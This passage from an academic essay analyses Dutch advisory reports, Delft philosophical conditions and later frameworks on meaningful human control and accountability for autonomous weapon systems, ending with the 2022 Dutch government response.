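Even when nobody intends to misuse a weapon, the people who understand it may not be the people who accept responsibility for its use. In one case, the programmers are well aware of the weapon's limits but do not feel responsible for its use, because they assume that commanders will make the morally important decisions properly. The commanders accept that these decisions are theirs, but they overestimate what the weapon can do because they lack training or experience. Suppose the programmers know that the weapon cannot tell a school bus from a troop carrier, and leave the matter to the commander. She does not know about this limit; if she did, she would keep the weapon away from the road. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that there is arguably a responsibility gap here, because no one person meets the tracing condition.

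This is a convincing account of how control can fail. It is less clear that nobody is to blame, because the Delft account's treatment of the pilot suggests looking further back in time. If the commander skipped a course that her army offered, she resembles the drunk driver, and her ignorance is her own fault. If the army offered no course, she is more like the driver whose tea was drugged, and responsibility may trace to the officials who introduced the weapon without training anyone to use it. The programmers may also be to blame. They do not feel responsible, but people can also meet the condition by being in a position to understand that others may blame them, and the programmers may well be in that position.

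There would be a complete gap in blame only if everyone along the chain had good grounds for relying on the others. That could happen in a large organisation, but the case as described does not establish that it did. It is clear, though, that before the attack nobody was both able and motivated to prevent it. A court might still convict someone afterwards, but that would be too late to protect the children on the bus.

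### How far the criticism reaches the councils

The Delft paper responds to Roorda, and its reference list does not include the 2015 report by the Advisory Council on International Affairs and the CAVV. Its criticism therefore applies to the councils only as far as they share Roorda's argument. They share much of it, and they cite him both on the steps of targeting and where they expect commanders to use highly complex weapons with restraint. Roorda also thanked Terry Gill, a member of the councils' joint committee, for comments on his chapter.

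The councils had already asked for most of the knowledge that the Delft authors find missing. Their three components of control included training, testing and sufficient information. They also described a duty of care under international law, which obliges states to buy weapons from reliable producers, test them adequately, and make sure commanders understand them well enough to anticipate the effects of deploying them. They wrote that problems might arise where a weapon's operators know far more about it than their commander, a situation similar to the Delft gap case. They wanted the legal review of new weapons to ensure that commanders can properly carry out their responsibilities. By these standards the commander in the gap case lacks meaningful control, and the Delft authors would agree.

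The disagreement is about accountability. The councils held that there is no accountability gap as long as humans make the decision to deploy, and the commander in the gap case did make it. But under the Dutch standard, she was reckless only if she knowingly accepted a substantial risk, and someone who sincerely overrates her weapon has not. The councils also write that a commander is liable if she "should have known", which is a lower standard, but they do not explain how the two standards fit together. They discuss inadequately trained operators but not inadequately trained commanders.

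The state might still be liable for neglecting its duty of care, but its liability alone would not satisfy the tracing condition, which requires an individual who could have seen the danger and felt obliged to act on it.

The Delft authors say that Roorda, like the councils, denies there is an accountability gap. His chapter is more cautious than that, because it leaves the question of whether anyone is legally responsible for a breach to criminal law and the law of state responsibility. On this point, their criticism fits the councils better than Roorda, whom they were answering.

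The councils say less about whether commanders feel responsible. They call ethical instruction essential to military training at all levels, and they stress that commanders are personally accountable. Both probably help, but neither ensures that a commander who relies on a computer still feels responsible for its attacks. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would have armed forces check whether she does. They treat social and institutional practices as something to design, along with the machine and its surroundings, and they want psychological research into whether people are able and motivated to do their part when needed.

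### Weapons that learn

Tracing has a weakness, which is that the later outcome may not have been foreseeable when the person made the earlier choice. The Delft account quotes the philosopher Manuel Vargas on how enthusiastically almost everyone in the free will debate appeals to tracing, but the article it quotes, *The Trouble with Tracing* (2005), is about this problem. Drink is an easy case because everyone knows that it impairs driving. Suppose instead that the driver took a prescribed pill with no warning on the packet and fell asleep at the wheel an hour later. His choice to take the pill led to the accident, but there was nothing wrong with that choice.

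The objection does not require people to foresee every detail. The drunk driver is responsible because he could foresee that kind of accident, even though he could not have known which cyclist he would hit. The commander who launches a Harpy can also answer for the attack without knowing which radar it will strike. The councils ask for roughly the same when they write that a commander should be able to foresee what might happen but need not predict exactly what will.

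Even this may not be possible with a weapon that learns. If engineers train the weapon beforehand and then freeze its software, they can test the same version that the commander will launch, although their tests may miss a flaw like that of the husky classifier. If the weapon keeps learning in the field, the tests apply only to an earlier version. The commander's and the engineers' understanding then goes out of date, so perhaps nobody further up the chain could have foreseen the outcome either.

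The councils' answer that complexity is no excuse works well for a commander who knows she cannot predict the weapon and launches it near civilians anyway. She is to blame for taking that risk, though she may or may not be to blame for the particular atrocity that follows. The answer works less well if competent testers assured her that the weapon would stay within its limits. She then relied on others, as the pilot does, and if the testers also had good grounds, tracing back leads to no one at fault.

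The councils thought that a true accountability gap could arise only with weapons that leave humans out of the whole targeting process, and they considered such weapons decades away. A weapon that learns in the field could create such a gap sooner, because people might still choose the area, the type of target and the moment of launch but be unable to foresee what the weapon will do. The councils recognised that people lose control when they cannot foresee this, but did not revise their claim about accountability.

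The Delft condition handles this case better, because a weapon that nobody is in a position to understand already fails the condition before launch. Vargas's objection makes it harder to blame the commander afterwards, but it doesn't weaken the demand that someone understand the weapon first. If anything, it supports that demand.

### Checking real systems

This demand is useful in practice only if someone can check whether a system meets it. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, sets out a general procedure for applying the two Delft conditions. Calvert, who works on transport at Delft, draws on research into weapons, cars and health care. Assessors first divide the system into parts. They identify the people and machines that operate it directly, then those who influence it from further away, such as designers, trainers and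 regulators. After that, they examine tracing and tracking.

For tracing, the assessors map the chain of control from each person to the machine. They ask how much control each person can exert and whether that person has the knowledge and ability to exert it. Training, licences or formal certification can provide some assurance, and the assessors also look for backups in case a person or a part fails. Calvert expects the results to change over time, because users learn from experience and designers update the software. A commander who understood last year's version of a weapon might therefore fail the check this year.

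In the Delft gap case, such a check would probably reveal that the commander overrates the weapon, if the assessor understood it better than she did. It might well miss the programmers' attitude. Calvert's definition of tracing includes awareness of one's own moral role, but he says this is not his main focus, and his procedure deals mainly with knowledge and ability. An assessor could also credit the programmers with the knowledge and the commander with the sense of responsibility, and so pass a system that fails the original condition. To avoid this, the assessor would have to look for both in the same person.

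Calvert also describes a model for automated driving that scores how far each person involved can exert meaningful control. He reports that research on such measurements is still under way, that it tends to be specific to one field, and that progress in defence has stalled. He adds that tracking is harder to capture in his framework than tracing.

His worked example is a diagnostic system in a hospital. Doctors must review and approve its diagnoses before they decide on treatment, and it alerts them when its confidence is low. This gives a doctor who has overrated the system another chance to notice, which a commander doesn't have once she has launched a weapon that nobody can recall. An assessor would therefore have to establish before the launch what she understands about the weapon and whether she accepts that she will answer for it.

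## Control from design to deployment: the 2021 advice and after

In June 2020 the Dutch government asked for an update of the 2015 report, partly to prepare for a review of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in Geneva at the end of 2021. The Advisory Council on International Affairs and the CAVV responded in December 2021 with *Autonomous Weapon Systems: The Importance of Regulation and Investment*. They advised the Netherlands to buy and help develop weapons with a good deal of autonomy, because rival states were doing so and because no human can react fast enough to a hypersonic missile. They also wanted tighter rules for these weapons and an explicit ban on weapons they called fully autonomous.

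The councils considered the ban the most important change since 2015, when they saw no need for new law. They still thought a moratorium inappropriate, because much of the technology is civilian and states disagree about which weapons a moratorium should cover. But they now wanted a protocol to the Convention that would spell out a prohibition. In their view, humanitarian law already contains this prohibition, because a weapon without human control cannot apply the rules on distinction, proportionality and precaution. Using weapons under meaningful human control could remain lawful, even against enemy soldiers. The Red Cross, by contrast, opposes any use of autonomous weapons against people.

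The councils also dropped their old terms, humans "in", "on" or "beyond" the loop, which they wrote had not helped international efforts to agree on concepts and rules. They kept the idea behind the wider loop and extended it. The six steps of 2015 ran from the aims of an operation to the assessment of its effects, whereas the new advice starts with the people who design the weapon. The more autonomous a weapon is, the earlier in the process the councils want people to exercise control.

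### Three stages

The chapter on law and ethics draws on a paper that the CAVV commissioned from the Asser Institute, a research centre for international law in The Hague. Boutin (2021), in *Legal Questions Related to the Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, argued that the debate paid too much attention to the operator's final decision. If a weapon picks a target from millions of data points in a split second, a soldier who has to approve or reject it has little to go on. Operators also tend to trust such systems too much, a habit known as automation bias. Boutin therefore suggested moving important human decisions to earlier stages. The councils printed a model that the Asser Institute made for them:

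- **Development.** Engineers write and test the software and build the weapon. They design its interaction with people so that people can keep control, and they build in compliance with the law and accountability.
- **Procurement.** The state that buys the weapon tests and certifies it, and reviews whether its use would be lawful.
- **Deployment.** Commanders take the strategic and operational decisions and operators carry them out. They exercise meaningful human control, monitor the weapon and can override it.

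The model has no stage for assessing an attack afterwards, which was the last of the six steps in 2015.

The councils were more hopeful about deployment than Boutin, who doubted that operators could meaningfully supervise complex systems that run on data. They wanted operators to be able to watch a weapon remotely and intervene, especially if it might kill. This addresses the weakest point of the 2015 report, which accepted weapons that nobody could stop after launch. If Boutin is right about speed, intervention will seldom help against a missile, but it could well help with a weapon that loiters over a town for hours, the case that worried the councils' critics most.

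The councils said that whoever decides to use a weapon should have a basic understanding of the information involved and of the context. They left open whether a person has to approve each target or only be able to block an attack. They listed criteria that regulators could use. Far-reaching autonomy may be acceptable against incoming projectiles, or for a short time in a small area with clearly defined targets. It is more acceptable where the state keeps civilians out, and less so where many are present. A weapon should switch itself off if it malfunctions or exceeds the planned time or area. These criteria would help a weapon meet the Delft tracking condition, but the councils took them from the Red Cross, SIPRI (the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute), and Amoroso and Tamburrini. As in 2015, the councils gave no figures for time or area.

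### What came from Delft

The advice cites the 2018 paper by Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven twice. One endnote lists it with works by Ekelhof and Roorda, for the remark that some countries see human control as an ethical question, others as a legal or a military one. The Delft paper is presumably cited for the ethical view, although the note does not match sources to views. The other endnote supports the statement that ethical considerations and legal criteria belong in the design phase, when engineers settle the weapon's parameters, its software and the assessments it should be able to make. In 2015 the councils had also credited Delft with an idea about design.

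The advice does not use tracking or tracing as a test. The councils want the consequences of using a weapon to be traceable to a person or a state, but they credit this idea to SIPRI (2021). The "basic understanding" that they ask of users resembles the first half of the tracing condition. Their three sources for it are a paper for the NGO Article 36, the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, and Ekelhof. Boutin cites the same three. The resemblance is therefore poor evidence of Delft influence.

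Delft ideas also reached the advice through Boutin. Under her "compliance by design", engineers treat legal duties as requirements for the system. She derived this approach from value-sensitive design, for which she cites a 2013 chapter by van den Hoven, and she does not cite the 2018 paper. The older Delft idea about design therefore seems to have shaped the advice more than the Delft theory of control did.

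Much of the rest came from other people. The councils cite Ekelhof's 2019 dissertation for the recommendation to spread control over several stages, and *Governing autonomous weapon systems* (2021), from The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, on agreements with manufacturers. Ekelhof is also one of the 18 experts the councils list as consulted. Three others came from the research organisation TNO and two from the University of Twente, but none came from Delft. The list does not include van den Hoven, whom the councils had consulted in 2015.

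Delft had indirect contacts with people involved in the advice. *The Military Applicability of Robotic and Autonomous Systems* (Rademaker, 2021) lists two people from Delft, Ilse Verdiesen and Casper Chorus, on the sounding board of another HCSS project. One analyst on that project, Patrick Bolder, advised the councils, and another, Klaudia Klonowska, assisted Boutin. Delft ideas could have reached the advice this way, but nothing in the advice establishes that they did.

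In the section on liability, the councils also cite a 2021 article by Verdiesen, Santoni de Sio and Virginia Dignum to support a single sentence, which recommends stronger human control at the "technical, socio-technical and governance levels". Just before that sentence, the councils concede that possibly nobody will be legally liable for the harm an autonomous weapon does, because each person properly performed their assigned role. In 2015 they had said there was no accountability gap as long as humans decided to deploy the weapon.

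To fill this gap, the councils now suggested strict liability, which would make a state answer for damage from a technical failure even if it had done nothing wrong. They acknowledged that this would require a new treaty. Victims might then be compensated, but no individual would have a stronger reason to prevent the harm. The councils said they recommended control at the three levels to keep the state from incurring responsibility, whereas Verdiesen and her co-authors had designed those levels to make people explain what they did.

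### Oversight in three layers

Verdiesen, who had ties to the Royal Netherlands Army as well as to Delft, developed the idea further in her doctoral thesis, *Comprehensive Human Oversight over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2024). Dignum and Santoni de Sio supervised the thesis. Her framework rests on a narrow definition of accountability, in which a person has to explain their conduct to a forum, such as a court or a parliament, that can ask questions, pass judgement and impose consequences. The framework divides control into three layers and three phases.

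| Layer | Before deployment | During deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | The weapon receives the right input from its operator | Feedback compares the weapon's output with its goal | People can verify and understand the output and how it came about |
| Socio-technical | Operators set limits and know what the weapon can and cannot do | Operators understand what the weapon is doing and supervise it | Operators can assess its behaviour and account for it |
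| Governance | Institutions settle who must account to whom | No oversight process found | A forum demands an account and can impose sanctions |

One of the framework's main findings is that the governance layer lacks a process for independently monitoring a weapon while it is in use. Without such monitoring, a later inquiry cannot independently confirm what happened. Verdiesen also compared the framework with the control instruments of the Dutch armed forces and found that autonomy causes problems mainly for operators during deployment, because a person cannot exercise ongoing control over a weapon that carries out its task alone. She suggests that armed forces may need new training, design methods and institutions.

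Accountability can fail in each layer. A machine may be so opaque that nobody can find out why it acted as it did. Its operators may lack the skill or motivation to interpret behaviour that an expert could explain. Or there may be no institution that presses commanders and engineers to explain their actions. The Delft gap case, in which programmers know a weapon's limits and an untrained commander overrates it, combines the last two failures.

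The framework also contains a criticism of the Delft account by people close to it. Tracking and tracing describe what must be true of a weapon and its users, but they do not provide an institution to check whether it is true. Verdiesen adds one. She also objects that Horowitz and Scharre's three components of control, which the councils adopted in 2015, apply to weapons in general. Her framework is good at finding missing mechanisms but less helpful in deciding how much an operator must understand, and filling every cell of the table would not settle that question.

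### One person or many

The councils write that control should "never be assigned to a single person" and that several people along the chain must share it. The Delft tracing condition requires at least one person who understands the weapon and recognizes that others may hold them responsible for it. The two rules are logically compatible, because several people can share control while at least one of them meets the Delft condition. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio also allow that a company or a state can be among those in control.

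The councils' rule could still produce something like the Delft gap case. Everyone along the chain could have the knowledge and training relevant to their own stage, as the councils ask, without anyone meeting both halves of the condition.

The councils saw some of this danger. They wanted a culture of "shared responsibility" without too much "fragmentation", and they expected guidelines, verification tools and certificates to help. Such tools can establish that everyone did their part, but the councils fear that nobody will be liable when everyone has.

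Both rules can hold if armed forces divide the work among many people but ensure that at least one of them fully meets the Delft condition. This person would have to know what the weapon can do and what its use may lead to, but not every line of code. The commander is the obvious candidate, because the councils already say that the user must understand the consequences of deployment well. Calvert points out that different teams and organisations help design and own a system, and stresses clear lines of responsibility between them. Those lines would have to lead to someone who knows enough to object.

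### The Harpy and the ban

The councils' ban depends on where they draw the line between semi-autonomous and fully autonomous weapons, and they draw it in more than one place. To explain autonomy they borrowed the five-level scale of their critics Amoroso and Tamburrini, who had developed it from a model by the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

1. A human selects the target and starts the attack.
2. The weapon suggests targets and a human chooses.
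3. The weapon selects targets and a human must approve them.
4. The weapon selects and attacks targets while a human supervises and can abort.
5. The weapon selects targets and starts attacks on the basis of goals set at the planning or activation stage, without further human involvement.

According to the councils, people have no control over weapons at level five, so these weapons are incompatible with humanitarian law. The Harpy seems to belong at this level because it finds and attacks a radar by itself after launch, but the councils list it as semi-autonomous. They took that category from the ethics committee of the French defence ministry, which reserves it for weapons that cannot change their preset criteria or start using lethal force without human intervention.

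The councils probably called the Harpy semi-autonomous because they meant to ban weapons that learn. Their summary describes fully autonomous weapons as ones that "self-learn rules" and attack without human involvement, while a Harpy keeps to the criteria it was given. Counting the launch as human intervention would also justify the label, but people plan and activate level five weapons too, so the ban would then cover almost nothing. If the councils did mean weapons that learn, the ban is a smaller change than it appears, because in 2015 they already thought that people could lose meaningful control of weapons that rewrite their own rules. This reading also fails to explain level five, which does not mention learning.

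If the scale determines which weapons are banned, the ban covers the Harpy, which the councils in 2015 had considered usable under strict conditions. Amoroso and Tamburrini would welcome that result, since they wanted to rule out the lowest level of human control. The Red Cross might welcome it too, because the Harpy triggers strikes that the user did not specify or does not even know about. According to *Value elicitation on a scenario of autonomous weapon system deployment*, such strikes are the organisation's acute concern.

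Calling the Harpy semi-autonomous does not solve the problem either. The councils kept their 2015 definition of an autonomous weapon, which Verdiesen prefers to the many others she compares because it includes preset criteria and a human decision to deploy. Under that definition, nobody can stop an attack once it is launched. But the councils now also want operators to be able to intervene, which is impossible with a weapon that fits the definition.

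The list of criteria is a better guide here than either label because, like the tracking condition, it distinguishes a short search of a closed radar belt from a day-long search over a city, even though both are at the same level of the scale.

### The government's answer

The ministers of foreign affairs and defence replied to the councils in June 2022 in a letter to parliament, the Dutch government's *Brief van de ministers van Buitenlandse Zaken en van Defensie* (2022). They accepted most of the advice, including the proposed ban in full. The Netherlands had long belonged to a group of countries that wanted to clarify existing law but were not ready to support a prohibition. It would now work for a prohibition, for example in a protocol to the Convention, and for more specific rules on permitted weapons.

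The ministers did not settle how broadly to define the weapons that would be banned. They warned that a definition that was too broad could ban the Goalkeeper and the Patriot air defence system, which they considered important for national security, and that one that was too narrow would have little effect. The letter does not mention the Harpy. The ministers also wanted the armed forces to be free to study fully autonomous weapons that an enemy might use.

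They accepted meaningful human control as the basis for regulation but declined to define it specifically. They wanted to preserve human judgement, and how much control this takes depends on the situation. A missile approaching a ship on the open sea calls for different limits than a chaotic fight in a densely populated area. Letting the requirement vary with the setting is reasonable, and the Delft authors did so too, though they wanted designers to settle it in advance. A government that leaves the requirement open has to settle it again for each weapon it buys, and two ministries or two allies may well settle it differently.

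On other points the ministers were more cautious than the councils. They rejected a duty to publish legal reviews of weapons in full, citing state security and commercial confidentiality, and promised only to explore state liability. They did want the mathematical models and data behind a weapon to be traceable and explainable at all times. This would help people understand a weapon, but it is a requirement for the technology, while the Delft condition concerns a person who can answer for the weapon's use. The ministers say they funded research including Ekelhof's dissertation, the SIPRI report and studies by the UN's disarmament research institute, but they name no work from Delft.

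The government also promised to organise an international conference on military AI and to request another update of the advice at the next key moment. Three years later, looking at the whole life of a weapon, as the councils wished to do, was still far from standard practice among scholars. Conn and Bode (2025), in *Establishing human responsibility and accountability at early stages of the lifecycle*, found that most ethical and legal discussions still focused on the moment of use. Such discussions typically begin after a system has done something undesirable and concern what happens next. By then, the designers and buyers have long since made their decisions.
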